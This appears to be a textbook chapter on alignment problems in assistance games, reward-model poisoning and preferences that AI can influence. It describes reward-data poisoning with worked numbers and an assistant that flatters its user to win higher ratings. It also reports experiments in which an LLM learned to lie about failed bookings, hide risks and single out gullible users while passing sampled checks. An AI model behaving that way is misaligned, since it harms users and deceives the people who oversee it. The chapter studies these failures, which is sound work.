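In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to deceive the machine, because it shares her reward. With several people, some may gain by misrepresenting what they want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a case in which people first choose among options themselves, and the machine then chooses for them to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Impossibility theorems about voting suggest that strategic behaviour will complicate the machine's task.

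In a constructed example, a machine cooks the same meal every day for Anna and Ben. It learns their preferences by watching each of them choose a dish, and assumes they choose honestly.

| Dish | Value to Anna | Anna's value, as inferred if she picks extra hot | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hot | 2 | 10 | −5 |
| Hot | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mild | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If Anna honestly picks hot, the machine learns her values and cooks medium, which has the highest sum, 8. If she picks extra hot, the machine infers that she can't stand milder food and cooks hot. Pretending gives her 3 less on the first day and 1 more at every later meal, so she benefits overall if the machine cooks more than three times. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far this kind of initial loss discourages people from misleading the machine.

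Anna gains 1 at each meal by exploiting the way the machine learns, while Ben loses 4. The result isn't worse for everyone, but it lowers the sum that the machine was supposed to maximise.

Someone who corrupts a reward model's training data can do the same. Developers often ask people to compare two answers, then fit rewards so that the difference between them equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. Suppose 60 per cent of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted difference is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. If an attacker replaces 10 per cent of the comparisons with votes for B, A's share falls to 54 per cent and the difference to 0.16. At 20 per cent, A's share is 48 per cent, and the model gives B the higher reward. The attacker can reverse the ranking by controlling about a sixth of the data, or less if honest raters are more evenly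 divided.

This also causes a loss on the intended objective, but not on every candidate objective, because B is the better answer under the objective that the attacker wants the model to learn.

### Preferences that the machine can change

In the game, θ is fixed, but people's preferences change, and machines can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets θ vary over time. At each step, the machine's action can affect the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the designers have to decide which function to use to evaluate each step.

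In one of their examples, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first showing is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further showing is worth +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine values each step by Bob's preferences at the time, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so it converts him.

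Bob's original reward function values ten showings at −1,000, and his later one values them at 1,000, so neither converting him nor leaving him alone is dominated. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best on every reward function the person could come to have. They note that the influence could seem welcome in another story with the same numbers, such as one where someone learns to enjoy something worthwhile. The mathematics is the same whether a person has learned something or their preferences have merely drifted.

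They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the machine.

| Objective | How it evaluates the machine's behaviour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the person has at each step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores what earlier selves thought of the influence |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person starts with | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
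| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the machine | Can't count improvements that the machine makes possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but preferences must evolve as they would have without the machine | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate reward at each step | Makes the machine less capable, and some influence pays at once |
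| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Must do at least as well as inaction on every reward function, and no other such policy may improve on it | Often permits only inaction |

A machine that uses the person's initial preferences gains nothing by making her easier to satisfy, but it can still change her as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he will hate the life once he has it. A machine that follows those initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is.

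Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD comes closest to the dominance principle. It requires "unambiguous desirability" (UD), meaning that every reward function the person could come to have must rank the machine's policy at least as high as doing nothing. The machine may still influence the person if its policy meets this condition. In Bob's case, only inaction does, and the same is true wherever the person could acquire preferences that oppose anything useful the machine might do.

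Carroll and colleagues also observe that real-time reward can lead the machine away from a policy that is best on every reward function. In a constructed example, an assistant works for a user for three days. On the first day it can spend part of its time flattering him, which makes him a permanently more generous judge. Under his original standards, a full day's work earns 2 points and a day with flattery earns 1. Under his generous standards, they earn 20 and 19.

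| Plan | By his original standards | By his generous standards | Ratings he actually gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work all three days | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Flatter him on the first day, then work | 5 | 59 | 41 |

The assistant flatters the user first because it chooses by the total of the ratings he actually gives, even though working every day would be better by both sets of standards. Like the child who gave something up to ask its mother, it does worse on every candidate objective so that it will be evaluated by a more generous one. The user can therefore complain whichever standards he adopts, whereas conspiracy theories harmed Bob by only one standard and pleased him by the other.

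A shorter planning horizon would remove this incentive, since an assistant that considered only the first day would choose the 2 points for working. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, influence always becomes worthwhile over a long enough horizon if it permanently raises the average reward. But shortening the horizon can also encourage influence. Clickbait gets an immediate response but later reduces users' trust in a recommendation system, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

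### Language models trained on users' ratings

Experiments show that training can teach language models to manipulate users even in very short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training then made highly rated behaviour more likely. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations, and the model replied only once or twice in each conversation.

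| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for harmful desires, such as drug use | To encourage them |
| Help with bookings, where the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or steer users away from booking |
| Advice about a risky action | Feeling good after taking it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

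The model started out behaving almost entirely well in most settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then divided the users in the therapy setting into gullible or dependent people, who rewarded encouragement, and independent people, who didn't. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their earlier interactions and encouraged their harmful desires. It behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

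Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

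These results depend on how the simulated users gave ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience afterwards. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how often real users would reward manipulation. But they show that a model trained in a common way can learn to find and exploit a small group of users who reward manipulation, even if no one designed it to look for them.

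The models earned more approval while serving users worse, so they lost value only on the intended objective, whereas the flattering assistant lost value on every candidate objective. The models' own objective didn't change, since ratings determined their reward throughout. The training method in these experiments gave full credit for a thumbs-up that a model had obtained by lying about a booking, whereas a machine in an assistance game would discount it because it would treat ratings as evidence of what the user wants.
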